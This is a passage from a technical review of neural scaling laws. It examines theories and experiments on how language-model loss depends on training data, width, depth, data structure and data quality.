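Lee and colleagues describe each optimizer by how strongly it rescales its steps as the logits grow. Their argument is shorter if we include this rescaling in the step size. Let h be the resulting effective step size per example, and let D be the number of examples seen in a single pass.

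1. The logit scale grows by about h/s² per example, so s³ ∝ hD.
2. Noise in the gradient keeps knocking the student off course. The resulting loss is proportional to h times the variance of the gradient, and this variance is proportional to 1/s, the share of inputs still in doubt. The tangential part is therefore proportional to h/s.
3. Substituting h ∝ s³/D turns this into s²/D.

With constants a and b, the total is

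L = a/s + b·s²/D.

The loss now depends on the optimizer only through the value of s that it reaches. In a run with fixed settings, s grows as D^α_r, so the first term falls with exponent α_r and the second with exponent α_t = 1 − 2α_r, which gives **2α_r + α_t = 1**. A developer who tunes the learning rate for each D effectively chooses s. If s is too small, the student's predictions are not peaked enough, and if it is too large, the student is poorly aligned with the teacher. The loss is lowest when s ∝ D^(1/3), which makes both terms, and so the loss, fall as **D^(−1/3)**.

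To test this, Lee and colleagues took the lowest loss at each D over 16 learning rates and eight batch sizes. The fitted exponents were 0.341 for both SGD and Adam, 0.332 for Muon, and 0.333 to 0.337 for three optimizers intermediate between SGD and Adam. The theory also predicts the tangential share of the total loss at the optimum. For SGD, the predicted share is 30% after a correction for how misalignment affects logit growth, and the measured share was 29.6%. The prediction uses no fitted constant, so this match supports the mechanism more strongly than another exponent near 1/3 would.

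SignGD, the seventh optimizer, is an exception. Its exponent was 0.315 with both the learning rate and batch size tuned, but only 0.19 at a fixed batch size of 64. In longer runs, it deviated from the one-third law even with both tuned. Adam also deviated from the law when its memory of past gradients was shortened so much that its updates resembled SignGD's.

Learning-rate schedules mostly changed the coefficient. Several common schedules lowered the loss by 30% to 60% and kept the exponent within 0.03 of 1/3, as long as the peak learning rate stayed within 2.5 times the best constant rate. Schedules that end at zero gave much steeper curves if the peak could rise without limit as D grew, but large networks become unstable at learning rates that high.

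### A relation among exponents

Lee and colleagues compare their sum rule to the Rushbrooke relation, α + 2β + γ = 2. Each follows from a rescaling that leaves the equations unchanged. In Lee's model, multiplying s by any factor λ, D by λ³ and the loss by 1/λ leaves the formula for L unchanged.

However, members of a universality class share each individual exponent, and these optimizers do not. By that standard, switching from SGD to Adam is a relevant perturbation of a single training run and is irrelevant only to the lowest loss that tuning can reach with a given amount of data.

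In another respect the sum rule is more informative than the Rushbrooke relation, which is the same for every class. The number 2 in the sum rule depends on how many inputs lie near a decision boundary. If the density of gaps vanishes as g^ν when g approaches zero, the rule becomes

2α_r/(ν + 1) + α_t = 1,

and the tuned exponent becomes (ν + 1)/(ν + 3). An ordinary density has ν = 0 and gives 1/3. With ν = 1, near ties become rare and the exponent is 1/2. If there are no inputs at all within some distance of the boundary, the loss eventually falls almost as fast as 1/t. The same formula allows an excess of near ties, and ν = −0.5 would give 0.2.

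Since ν can take any value above −1, there is again a continuous range of classes, set by a property of the data. But ν = 0 is special in a way that no particular spectrum or manifold dimension is, because it covers every density that is finite and non-zero at a tie. Any other value requires a reason for ambiguous cases to be missing or unusually common. Ordinary language has many contexts in which two continuations are about equally likely. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore found non-zero densities at zero gap in Pythia-12B, both for attention heads and for the output layer, but those gaps come from the model's own logits, so they are only indirect evidence about the text.

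Randomness in the text is a more serious complication. In Lee's model the label is always the teacher's top choice, so gradient noise fades as the student becomes confident. In real text, the token that follows "my favourite pet is a" varies from one document to the next, so gradient noise persists. If the gradient variance stayed constant, the tangential part would be proportional to s³/D instead of s²/D, and the tuned exponent at a constant learning rate would be 1/4. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training removes much of this noise, so 1/4 may not apply to real runs, but the argument for 1/3 does not carry over unchanged either. Kühn and colleagues also warn that uncertain labels can mask the one-third law.

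### From training time to dataset size

The laws of Liu and colleagues describe how loss falls with τ, whereas α_D describes how it falls with data. In a single pass with a fixed batch size and a fixed learning-rate schedule, τ is proportional to D, so the two exponents are equal. Developers don't usually keep these settings fixed. Lee and colleagues cite work on language models in which the best peak learning rate falls as D^(−0.32). With the batch size unchanged, τ then grows only as D^0.68, so a τ^(−1/3) decline in loss becomes a D^(−0.23) decline. Increasing the batch size with D would reduce α_D further.

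The tuned law avoids this problem because it directly describes the lowest loss for each D. Its exponent of 1/3 lies between Hoffmann's published α_D of 0.285 and the corrected value of 0.366, less than two standard errors below the latter. This is encouraging, but several data-dependent theories can also fit a value in that range.

The tuned law also does not fit the Pythia results well. Pythia's developers used Adam, and in Lee's model a single Adam run has no exponent of 1/3. Instead, the logits grow with an exponent of about 0.44 at first, and the loss curve bends. If this single-layer model described Pythia, the loss within each run should not have followed τ^(−1/3) so closely. Pythia's decaying learning rate and weight decay might explain the difference, but Lee's model has no weight decay, and its power law requires logits that grow without limit.

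How well one layer can represent a deep network is an open question. The toy models have fixed inputs, while each layer of a language model keeps changing the inputs to the next during training. The one-third law still held when Liu and colleagues added layers, trained a small network on handwritten digits, or gave the inputs a power-law spectrum. With a steep spectrum, however, the exponent came close to one-third only at the largest dataset sizes, where it was 0.34 for tuned SGD, compared with 0.41 over all sizes. A language model trained on text with such structure could therefore show a data-dependent exponent over the whole range measured so far and still belong to the one-third class.

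Lee's model also predicts that the best learning rate for Muon grows as the 0.57 power of the batch size, and a study of language models found 0.558. The model predicts that the best learning rate falls with D, with exponents of 0.21 to 0.25 for Muon and Adam at a constant learning rate, well below the 0.32 measured in language models. Lee and colleagues do not regard either comparison as a test of the theory. A better test would be to tune transformers separately at each dataset size, on several very different kinds of text, and check whether α_D stays at 1/3. Even if it did, α_N would remain unexplained, and Liu and Gore's proposal of a shared set of exponents relies on other mechanisms for width and depth.

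## Width, depth and the proposal that language models share one set of exponents

The one-third law leaves out the size of a transformer, which depends on its width and depth. Width, m, is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network, and depth, ℓ, is the number of layers that process this list one after another. Liu and Gore argue that the loss falls as 1/m and 1/ℓ for a wide range of data, and that today's large language models share the exponents of these two laws and the one-third law.

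### The geometry of interference

A language model with at most a few thousand dimensions has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and probably many more abstract concepts. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives a power law in width from this shortage of dimensions. An m-dimensional space has only m perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than m features must let their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

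Geometry determines the typical size of this interference.

1. Represent two features by vectors of length 1, and choose coordinates so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the second vector.
2. The squares of the second vector's m coordinates add up to 1. If its direction is random, each square is 1/m on average.
3. Squared error depends on the square of the interference, so the loss is proportional to 1/m.

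Training can't make the overlaps much smaller than those between random directions. The largest overlap among n unit vectors in m dimensions is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is close to 1/√m when n is much larger than m. This argument doesn't depend on how common each feature is. For cross-entropy, Liu, Liu and Gore expand the loss for small overlaps and argue that the main width-dependent term is again the squared overlap.

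### When data frequencies stop mattering

The test of this argument used a small network adapted from an earlier Anthropic model. Each input has n features, and feature i is active with probability p_i. The network compresses the input to m numbers, expands it again with the same weights, and applies a bias and ReLU, which filter out weak interference. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. Weight decay controlled the degree of superposition. Ordinary decay removed the vectors of rarer features, while a reversed version pushed every vector towards length 1.

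When superposition is weak, the network represents only about the m most common features, and its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. If the feature frequencies p_i fall as i^−q with q above 1, the loss falls as m^−(q−1), much as in the quantization model. In these experiments, the loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

Strong superposition removed most of this dependence. With 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for q = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 for linearly falling frequencies. In a smaller version of the model, changing the average number of active features changed the coefficient but not the exponent.

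Very steep frequencies still matter. The measured exponents roughly followed

α_m ≈ max{1, 2(q − 1)},

so the data affects the exponent only when q is above 1.5. The second expression comes from the limited supply of good directions. Only about m²/2 vectors can have overlaps as small as 1/√m, and the total frequency of the features beyond that rank falls as m^−2(q−1). This explains both candidate exponents but not why the larger one wins, since in a fixed sum the smaller one would. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that training shifts the error between common and rare features, but they present the rule as an observation.

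Superposition can also be incomplete without any weight decay. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow models gave some features no vector at all. Omitting a feature costs an amount that does not depend on width, whereas representing it adds interference that shrinks as 1/m. If E_a is the average number of active features, the two costs balance at a critical width of about

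m* ~ E_a · ln(n/E_a),

or roughly 265 in this example, up to a constant factor. Below m*, the loss depends only weakly on width, in a way set by the data. Above it, the model represents every feature and the loss falls approximately as 1/m. Guo and colleagues describe the change as a continuous phase transition.

Overlapping vectors alone are not enough to produce the 1/m law. The bigram model of Enoch and Dohmatob also represents tokens in fewer dimensions than there are tokens, but its embeddings are fixed and random, and its output is linear. If token frequencies fall with rank i as i^−q, the model's width exponent is q − 1 for q above 1. At q = 1 the loss falls only logarithmically with width, and below 1 it hardly falls until the width is comparable to the vocabulary size. Enoch and Dohmatob measured q ≈ 0.94 in both of their text collections, so their model predicts no power law in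 width for real text. This suggests that the 1/m law also needs learned vectors, a nonlinearity that filters interference, or both.

### The width exponent of open models

Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as features and studied the output matrix, which has one row of m numbers per token. The rows' mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies had q close to 1, well below the threshold of 1.5. Fitting the losses with a shared width term and a separate constant for each family and test dataset gave a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, N grows as m^2.52, so the corrected α_N of 0.35 implies a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

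These numbers are close to 1, but larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider, so the fitted exponent reflects both changes. The overlap measurement is weak evidence for the mechanism, because rows with random directions would also have squared overlaps of 1/m. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that measurements of the output matrix do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. It recommends testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or the feature statistics.

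### Layers as an ensemble

Each transformer layer adds a correction to the list of numbers it receives. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) consider three ways a network might use these corrections. The layers could build increasingly abstract features, follow a smooth path in small steps, or all make similar, noisy attempts at the same correction, so that their errors partly cancel.

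The last two possibilities both give power laws. The loss grows as the square of the final error, and independent errors from ℓ layers add up to √ℓ times the error of one layer.

| How the network uses its layers | Error per layer | Final error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging similar corrections | 1/ℓ | ℓ^−1/2 | **1/ℓ** |
| Following a smooth path | 1/ℓ² | ℓ^−3/2 | **1/ℓ³** |

On a smooth path, the error per layer is smaller because a short straight step deviates from the curve in proportion to the square of the step's length.

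To find out which case describes language models, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured how far each layer rotates a token's representation. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers rotated it by nearly 90°. The layers in between made similar small rotations for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper Pythia models the average rotation shrank roughly as 1/ℓ, which suggests that extra layers make finer corrections instead of adding new levels of abstraction. Successive corrections were only weakly correlated, although they should point in similar directions if the layers followed a smooth path.

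They also trained student networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When the teacher's layers were independent of one another, the depth exponent stayed close to 1. When the teacher's layers were all identical, so that its path was smooth, the exponent rose to about 3 after long training. Even with identical layers, the exponent was close to 1 early in training, and it stayed there when the targets were sharply peaked, apparently because the students learned too slowly to converge.

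This last result weakens one of the reasons Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues give for rejecting the smooth-path explanation, which is that it predicts an exponent of 3 at convergence. Language models have many sharply peaked targets, and developers usually stop training while the loss is still falling, so an exponent near 1 doesn't rule that explanation out. The weak correlation between corrections is better evidence for averaging, though Liu and colleagues accept that some other mechanism could produce the same pattern.

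In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why layers might behave as an ensemble. Their models had to find the two examples in the context that were most similar to a query and average their labels. With softmax attention, the reducible loss fell with a depth exponent close to 1 for every data spectrum they tried. With linear attention, which can't single out a few tokens, the loss stopped improving after a layer or two. On an easier task that required only one matching example, linear attention gave exponents that varied with the spectrum, and a single softmax layer solved the task completely.

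The harder experiment's design favours averaging, because each layer works from the same unchanged context and the output is the mean of the layers' predictions. Peng and colleagues found similar behaviour when they relaxed these simplifications, but they warn that the mechanism may not be universal or dominant. The 1/ℓ law also conflicts with *The Depth Delusion* (2026), which reports that width and depth have different scaling exponents and argues for wider, shallower transformers.

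### One law for time, width and depth

Liu and Gore add the three effects together. If the number of training tokens D is proportional to training time, which is only roughly true in practice, their law is

L = E + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ.

The coefficients c_D, c_m and c_ℓ absorb the details of the data and the architecture.

The exponent α_N is obtained by finding the width m and depth ℓ that give the lowest loss for a fixed number of parameters N. A large transformer has N ≈ 12m²ℓ.

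1. Replace ℓ by N/(12m²). The part of the loss that depends on size becomes c_m/m + 12c_ℓ·m²/N.
2. This is lowest when m³ = c_m·N/(24c_ℓ). Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), and their ratio m/ℓ stays at c_m/(2c_ℓ).
3. Both terms therefore fall as N^(−1/3), which gives **α_N = 1/3**.

Since α_D is also 1/3, the relation α_C = α_N·α_D/(α_N + α_D) gives α_C = 1/6. The best model size and the best amount of data each grow as C^(1/2), as Hoffmann's group found. At the compute-optimal point, limited data accounts for half of the reducible loss, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth.

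In this theory, α_D and α_N both equal 1/3 by coincidence. α_D comes from the way softmax slows learning, while α_N comes from a parameter count proportional to width squared times depth. If layers followed a smooth path and the depth exponent were 3, the same calculation would give α_N = 3/7, or about 0.43, and the best model size would no longer grow as C^(1/2).

The shape of a model has little effect on its loss near the optimum. Doubling the ratio of width to depth from its best value raises the reducible loss at the compute-optimal point by only about 3%. This agrees with Kaplan's finding, and it means that a family of models can follow N^(−1/3) closely without having exactly the best shape.

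### Fits with the exponents held fixed

Liu and Gore compared the law with three sets of models. In the main fits, they fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and adjusted only the coefficients and the floor. In separate checks, they let the exponents vary.

| Models | Data used in the main fit | Exponents when free |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Time: all 8 sizes. Width and depth: the 6 largest | Time: 0.31 to 0.37 (4 sizes) |
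| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 runs, without the 10 smallest datasets | α_m = 0.87 ± 0.06, α_ℓ = 0.97 ± 0.20, α_D = 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 runs, without the 80 highest losses | α_N = 0.30 ± 0.01, α_D = 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The fits with fixed exponents look good, but this shows only that the data are consistent with those exponents. Pythia provides the weakest test of width and depth, because Liu and Gore had only six losses from which to estimate c_m, c_ℓ and E. They acknowledge that its range of sizes makes the result less conclusive. Farseer, a set of runs from another scaling study, can't separate the effects of width and depth because its designers increased the two in exact proportion, so only the combined N^(−1/3) term is testable.

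It is reasonable to leave out undertrained models, since the law describes large, well-trained ones. But Liu and Gore chose how many Chinchilla and Farseer runs to exclude by minimizing the uncertainty of the coefficients in the fixed-exponent fit. This favours the runs on which the assumed law works best. They used the same subsets for the free-exponent checks.

The free exponents are close to the predictions but do not all agree within their errors. Farseer's α_N is more than three standard errors below 1/3, and Chinchilla's width exponent is about two below 1. For any width and depth exponents, the best shape gives

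α_N = 1/(2/α_m + 1/α_ℓ),

so Chinchilla's 0.87 and 0.97 imply α_N = 0.30, the same as Farseer's value. An exponent of 0.30 instead of 1/3 means that halving the size-limited part of the loss takes ten times as many parameters instead of eight.

The choice of runs also changes the result. When Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data, they excluded the 40 runs with the highest loss and obtained α_m = 0.98 ± 0.08, α_ℓ = 1.2 ± 0.3 and α_D = 0.30 ± 0.01, which imply α_N = 0.35. The two fits put α_N on opposite sides of 1/3, and their values of α_D differ by about three standard errors. Width and depth are even harder to separate because depth in the Chinchilla models grows fairly regularly with width, roughly as m^0.67.

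The compute law has a similar weakness. Liu and Gore grouped the runs by compute and found that the best model size scaled as N ∝ C^0.51 for Chinchilla and C^0.52 for Farseer. But they located each group's optimum with a curve that already contained N^(−1/3) and N^(1/3), so these results don't test the theory independently. The law also has no term for interactions between model size and data. Liu and Gore expect such terms to be small for large models, but Videau and colleagues found interactions in their own runs, along with a parameter exponent of only 0.23.

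The fitted coefficients differ between families, as the theory allows. For example, the best number of tokens per parameter is about 21 for Farseer, 36 for Chinchilla and 60 ± 38 for Pythia. Liu and Gore argue that if the exponents are fixed, developers will gain most in the near term by learning what controls these coefficients.

### Early and late training

Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which seems to contradict a universal 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat, softmax is only weakly nonlinear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become sharply peaked and the 1/3 law applies.

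The one-third law requires peaked predictions, so this proposal is reasonable, but the order of the two stages needs an explanation. If the total error were just the sum of a data-dependent error and a softmax error, the one with the smaller exponent would dominate late in training, not early. For the slope to steepen from 0.19 to 1/3, the data-dependent error must disappear or start to fall faster. In Cagnetta's experiments on TinyStories, the slope became shallower as the datasets grew, although the missing loss floor may have contributed.

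The theories also differ in what they assume limits the loss, which is a shortage of text in Cagnetta's theory and the number of training steps in the one-third law. Liu and Gore argue that steps, rather than unique data, may limit pre-training, and that developers with enough varied text could keep lowering the loss by reusing it. If so, both exponents could be correct for the same model, one for repeated training on scarce text and the other for a single pass over plentiful text.

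Researchers could test the reconciliation by training the same architecture on several texts with different predicted exponents and tracking how sharp its predictions become. If the reconciliation is right, the slopes should differ at first and then approach 1/3. This change should happen at a similar sharpness on every text, even if the models need different numbers of tokens to reach it. Training on artificially softened targets should delay the change or prevent it. If the slopes still differed long after the predictions had sharpened, the data-dependent claim would describe the results better.

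### Membership without the exponents

Liu and Gore define a universality class by its set of fixed exponents. If this is the only criterion for membership, the claim is circular. A language model with a width exponent of 0.6 would belong to another class, so no measurement could contradict the statement that members of the first class have an exponent of 1. Physicists avoid this problem because they can usually identify a magnet's class before measuring its exponents.

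The mechanisms behind the law suggest conditions that researchers could check without fitting a loss curve.

| Predicted exponent | Condition for membership | Possible measurement | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, 1/3 | Softmax with low-entropy targets | Entropy of the targets, spread of the logits | Data-dependent, or no power law |
| Width, 1 | All features represented, frequencies not too steep | Share of features with a vector, frequency counts | q − 1 or 2(q − 1) |
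| Depth, 1 | Layers make similar, independent corrections | Angles between successive corrections | 3 for a smooth path |

Softmax with low-entropy targets is the easiest of these conditions to apply, because nearly all current language models use softmax and much of text is predictable. It directly covers only the time exponent, though Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that softmax in attention may also matter for depth. For width, Guo and colleagues use the fraction of represented features to tell the two phases apart, much as physicists use magnetization. Measuring this fraction in a language model requires a list of the model's features, and tokens are only a rough substitute. Guo and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders, networks that extract features from another network's activity, to test more of their predictions.

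These criteria make the proposal falsifiable. A model narrower than its critical width should depart from the 1/m law, and Guo and colleagues cite work in which small models distilled from a larger one stopped improving below a width of the predicted form. A model that met all the conditions but had a different exponent would refute the theory rather than establish a new class.

The conditions are also largely separate, so a network could meet one and fail another. For example, replacing softmax attention with linear attention might change the depth exponent but not the width exponent. In the Ising class, two numbers at one fixed point determine all the main exponents, whereas here three mechanisms supply one exponent each, and no common theory requires them to occur together. The mechanisms may not be fully independent, however. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026)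 reports that superposition changes the time law in a toy model, making training exponents uniform when they would otherwise depend on the data statistics. Liu and Gore cite that result as preliminary evidence that other classes exist.

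## How exponents change with the data

To test whether scaling exponents are fixed or depend on the data, an experiment must change only the data. This is hard with natural data because two collections of text or photographs differ in many ways at once, so the most controlled experiments use artificial sequences.

### Random walks on random graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and at each step a walk moves to a randomly chosen neighbour of its current node. Each node is a token, and the model predicts the next one. The next node depends only on the current one, so the model just has to learn a table of probabilities.

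Barkeshli and colleagues' main graph had 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges placed at random, or about 13 neighbours per node. It contains no power law, since a random walk on it visits all nodes about equally often and correlations along the walk fade exponentially. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents α_N = 1.03 for model size and α_D = 0.75 for data. (They label each exponent by the quantity they hold fixed, so their α_D is α_N here and their β_N is α_D here.) A power law plus a constant had about 7 times less squared error than the best exponential for model size, and 24 times less for data.

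They repeated the experiment on other graphs, including some where certain steps were more likely than others. One graph had a few highly connected hubs, so its node frequencies and step probabilities both followed power laws. The table gives the mean exponent and its standard deviation across fits.

| Graph | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nodes | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.68 ± 0.02 |
| 8,192 nodes | 1.03 ± 0.13 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
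| 8,192 nodes, uneven steps | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| 8,192 nodes, with hubs | 0.82 ± 0.13 | 0.74 ± 0.03 |
| 50,000 nodes | 2.44 ± 0.35 | 1.36 ± 0.24 |
| 50,000 nodes, uneven steps | 2.17 ± 0.53 | 0.85 ± 0.15 |

These results show that a power law in the loss does not require one in the data. Theories based on spectra, skill frequencies or Zipf's law may still be right about text, but they can't be the general explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might instead develop in the network's internal activity during training.

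α_D hardly changes among the three graphs with 8,192 nodes, so adding power laws to the data is close to an irrelevant perturbation there. It changes much more with graph size, which counts against the fixed-exponent claim. This doesn't support the existing data-dependent theories either, since the number of nodes isn't the property that sets the exponent in any of them. The largest graph is less certain evidence because its nodes have about 80 neighbours instead of 13, and for model size the power law fitted only three times better than an exponential.

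A learner that simply counts how often each step occurs gives a baseline for α_D. Its reducible loss on a graph with n nodes and e edges is about (2e − n)/(2D), so its exponent is 1. The transformers had exponents below 1 on the smaller graphs. On the largest, their exponent was above 1, perhaps because all neighbours were equally likely and the model only had to learn which nodes were neighbours. Making the steps unequally likely removes that shortcut, and the exponent fell to 0.85.

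Some of the variation in α_N comes from the way N counts parameters. A two-layer transformer of width m has about 24m² parameters in its layers, plus m for each node in the graph, because each node is a vocabulary token. With 1,000 nodes, the layers hold most of the parameters and N grows almost as m². With 50,000 nodes, the token embeddings hold most of them until m reaches about 2,000. If the loss fell as 1/m on every graph, α_N would be between 0.50 and 0.57 on the smallest graph and between 0.60 and 0.95 on the largest, for widths from 128 to 4,096. The parameter count can therefore explain part of the increase, but not an exponent above 2.

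### From word pairs to natural language

Barkeshli and colleagues then built four training sets, each closer to real text than the last. The first is a random walk over the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary, with step probabilities taken from word pairs in FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. They dropped pairs that occurred five times or fewer, leaving 33 million of 130 million. The next two sets are text sampled from one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on the same pages, and the last is the pages themselves. They trained two-layer transformers on all four sets with the same recipe. The entropy column gives a rough estimate of the floor, in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

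| Training data | Entropy | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.05 |
| Natural text | 3.18 | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.09 |

The paper describes a steady fall in α_N as the data becomes more complex, with α_D staying near 0.5. But in these matched runs, nearly all of the fall in α_N happens at the first step up in complexity, and α_D also falls slightly. A different training recipe with longer contexts gave α_N = 0.35 and α_D = 0.51 for natural text, so any change at the last step depends on the recipe.

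The first step is strong evidence that data can change an exponent. α_N falls by almost half even though vocabulary, model widths and training recipe stay the same. Word and word-pair frequencies should also be similar in the two datasets, since both come from the same pages. The drop is therefore evidence against the fixed-exponent claim and against any version of the data-dependent claim in which word frequencies alone set α_N. It is consistent with versions based on longer-range structure, because the word-pair data lacks that structure.

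Enoch and Dohmatob's model, which has fixed random embeddings, predicts no power law in width m for word pairs with realistic frequencies. Transformers with learned embeddings did show a clear power law on word pairs. Their α_N of 0.98 is about what a 1/m law would give when the vocabulary table dominates the parameter count. The α_N of 0.50 for natural text is somewhat too low for that law.

Barkeshli and colleagues warn that the exponents change with the range of data used in the fit. The random-graph results also depended more on careful tuning than the results for natural text did. The researchers suggest that perfect tuning at every model size might remove the power law in N, because small models can often represent a good solution that training fails to find.

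### Whether peaked targets exclude these cases

Liu and Gore cite the random-graph experiments as evidence that power laws in the loss can arise without power laws in the data. The experiments support this, but the exponents differ from those Liu and Gore propose. Their one-third law applies only to softmax models with low-entropy (peaked) targets, so some of these datasets may fall outside their universality class.

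The word-pair data probably has flat targets. In the model of Liu and colleagues, targets are peaked when the logit scale is well above √(2 ln n), or 4.65 for this vocabulary. By a rough calculation with normally distributed logits, that scale corresponds to an entropy of about 4 nats. The word-pair data is well above 4 nats, the sampled texts are close to it, and natural text is below it. But flat targets should produce no power law in that model, and the word-pair runs gave the cleanest power laws in the series. If these runs are excluded, they don't count against the one-third law, but some other mechanism must explain their power laws.

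The random graph with 8,192 nodes is harder to exclude. Its targets have an entropy of about 2.6 nats out of a possible 9, and they give zero probability to more than 8,000 tokens, so the logit gaps have to keep growing. It therefore meets the stated condition for the class, but its α_D of 0.75 contradicts the class's exponent of 1/3. However, the derivation also requires near ties between tokens, and this graph has none between right and wrong answers, because the neighbours of a node are exactly tied and every other node is impossible. Without near ties the loss can fall almost as fast as 1/t, so 0.75 is unsurprising. Low entropy is therefore not sufficient for membership in the class, and the condition must also require near ties.

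Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore regard the softmax in attention as a second source of the one-third law. This softmax is unlikely to matter for random walks, because the next step depends only on the current node, so there is no earlier token for attention to pick out.

For natural text, α_D was 0.41 or 0.51 depending on the recipe. Liu and Gore could reply that these small models are still in the early, data-dependent stage of training.

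### Re-encoding the data

The same information can reach a network in many forms. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, argue that the form doesn't affect the exponents as long as the re-encoding is invertible, meaning that someone could recover the original data exactly. Their proof has three parts:

1. **Floor.** Any predictor for the original data also works on the re-encoded data if it first undoes the encoding. The best possible loss is therefore the same, and so is E.
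2. **Data.** A learner could decode every example and then proceed as before, so it needs no extra data, and α_D is the same.
3. **Model size.** A network's first layer can absorb an invertible linear map. A smooth invertible map leaves the target function as smooth as it was, so the number of parameters needed to approximate it grows at the same rate.

This applies to the best possible predictor, but a fixed architecture trained by gradient descent has no built-in way to undo the encoding. Encryption with a fixed key is invertible, yet no practical amount of training would let a transformer predict securely encrypted text as well as plain text. Rearranging the pixels of every photograph in the same way is also invertible, but it destroys the local patterns that convolutional networks rely on. Han and colleagues accept that optimization could still cause differences.

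The proof also conflicts with the spectral theories if it applies to trained networks. An invertible linear map can stretch a dataset's low-variance directions until all directions have equal variance, and in Maloney's model such data has no scaling law. Manifold dimension does not create this conflict, because smooth invertible maps preserve it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) lists preprocessing and whether the network learns features among the things that can change an exponent.

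When Han and colleagues applied random matrices and fixed, invertible neural networks to text, images and speech, the scaling curves barely changed. This is evidence that many details of representation are irrelevant perturbations, but the re-encodings were mild. For text, they transformed tokens or their embeddings, which is far less drastic than encryption.

### Noise and data quality

Re-encodings that lose information are a different matter. Let ρ be the share of the information about the target that survives. Han and colleagues propose the law

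L = A/N^α_N + (B/D^α_D)·ρ^−ν + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ.

Losing information raises the data coefficient and the floor but does not change either exponent. For web text with merged tokens, the fitted values are ν = 0.19, κ = 2.61 and μ = 1. With these values, losing half the information raises the data coefficient by only 14% but raises the floor by 1.3, and extra data cannot undo the rise in the floor.

Their own measurements do not keep α_D constant. On hospital records of patients' vital signs, where the task was to predict whether the patient would die, the exponent fell as they added noise:

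| Information kept, ρ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured α_D | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Predicted α_D | – | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

It also fell for ImageNet photographs, from 0.31 to 0.25 with mild noise and from 0.28 to 0.20 with heavy quantization (rounding to a few levels). To get the predicted values, Han and colleagues calculated losses from their law and fitted the usual formula to them. But for any one value of ρ, those losses follow the formula exactly, with α_D = 0.32. An unrestricted fit would return 0.32, so the lower predictions must come from restrictions on the fit.

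Either noise lowers the exponent, which would contradict the law, or errors in the floor are distorting the fitted exponent. The second is a serious possibility because the paper gives the measured floor for the noisiest hospital data as 5.14 in one place and 4.15 in another. Both values are far above 0.69 nats, the cross-entropy of assigning equal probability to two outcomes, so either the loss is on another scale or the fits are unreliable.

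Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) had earlier proposed a simpler law in *Scaling Laws Revisited*. Its data term is B/(D^α_D·Q^γ), where the quality Q is the share of uncorrupted training samples. They trained models on web text and on English–German translation, using three dataset sizes and corrupting between 0% and 50% of the samples. In each corrupted sample, they replaced half the tokens with random ones (for web text) or blanks (for translation).

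In the fitted law, α_D ≈ 0.40 and γ ≈ 0.40 for web text, and α_D ≈ 0.25 and γ ≈ 0.17 for translation. D tokens of quality Q are then equivalent to D·Q^(γ/α_D) clean tokens. If half the samples are corrupt, a web-text dataset is equivalent to a clean one about 50% of its size, and a translation dataset to a clean one about 62% of its size.

Subramanyam and colleagues assumed a single α_D for all quality levels, so their fit alone doesn't show that quality leaves the exponent unchanged. But the extra loss from corruption grew nearly as their law predicts at all three dataset sizes, which gives the assumption some support. They also cite Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that in translation, moderate noise mainly shifted the curve and left the exponent unchanged. When Subramanyam and colleagues tested their web-text models on a different collection of text, the floor rose from 3.44 to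 about 4.55, while α_D stayed at 0.39 to 0.40.

The two laws differ on whether poor data raises the floor, probably because they describe different kinds of damage. Subramanyam and colleagues corrupted only some of the samples, so an unlimited supply would still contain unlimited clean text. Han and colleagues degraded every example, so adding more data would never supply clean ones.

### Data pruning

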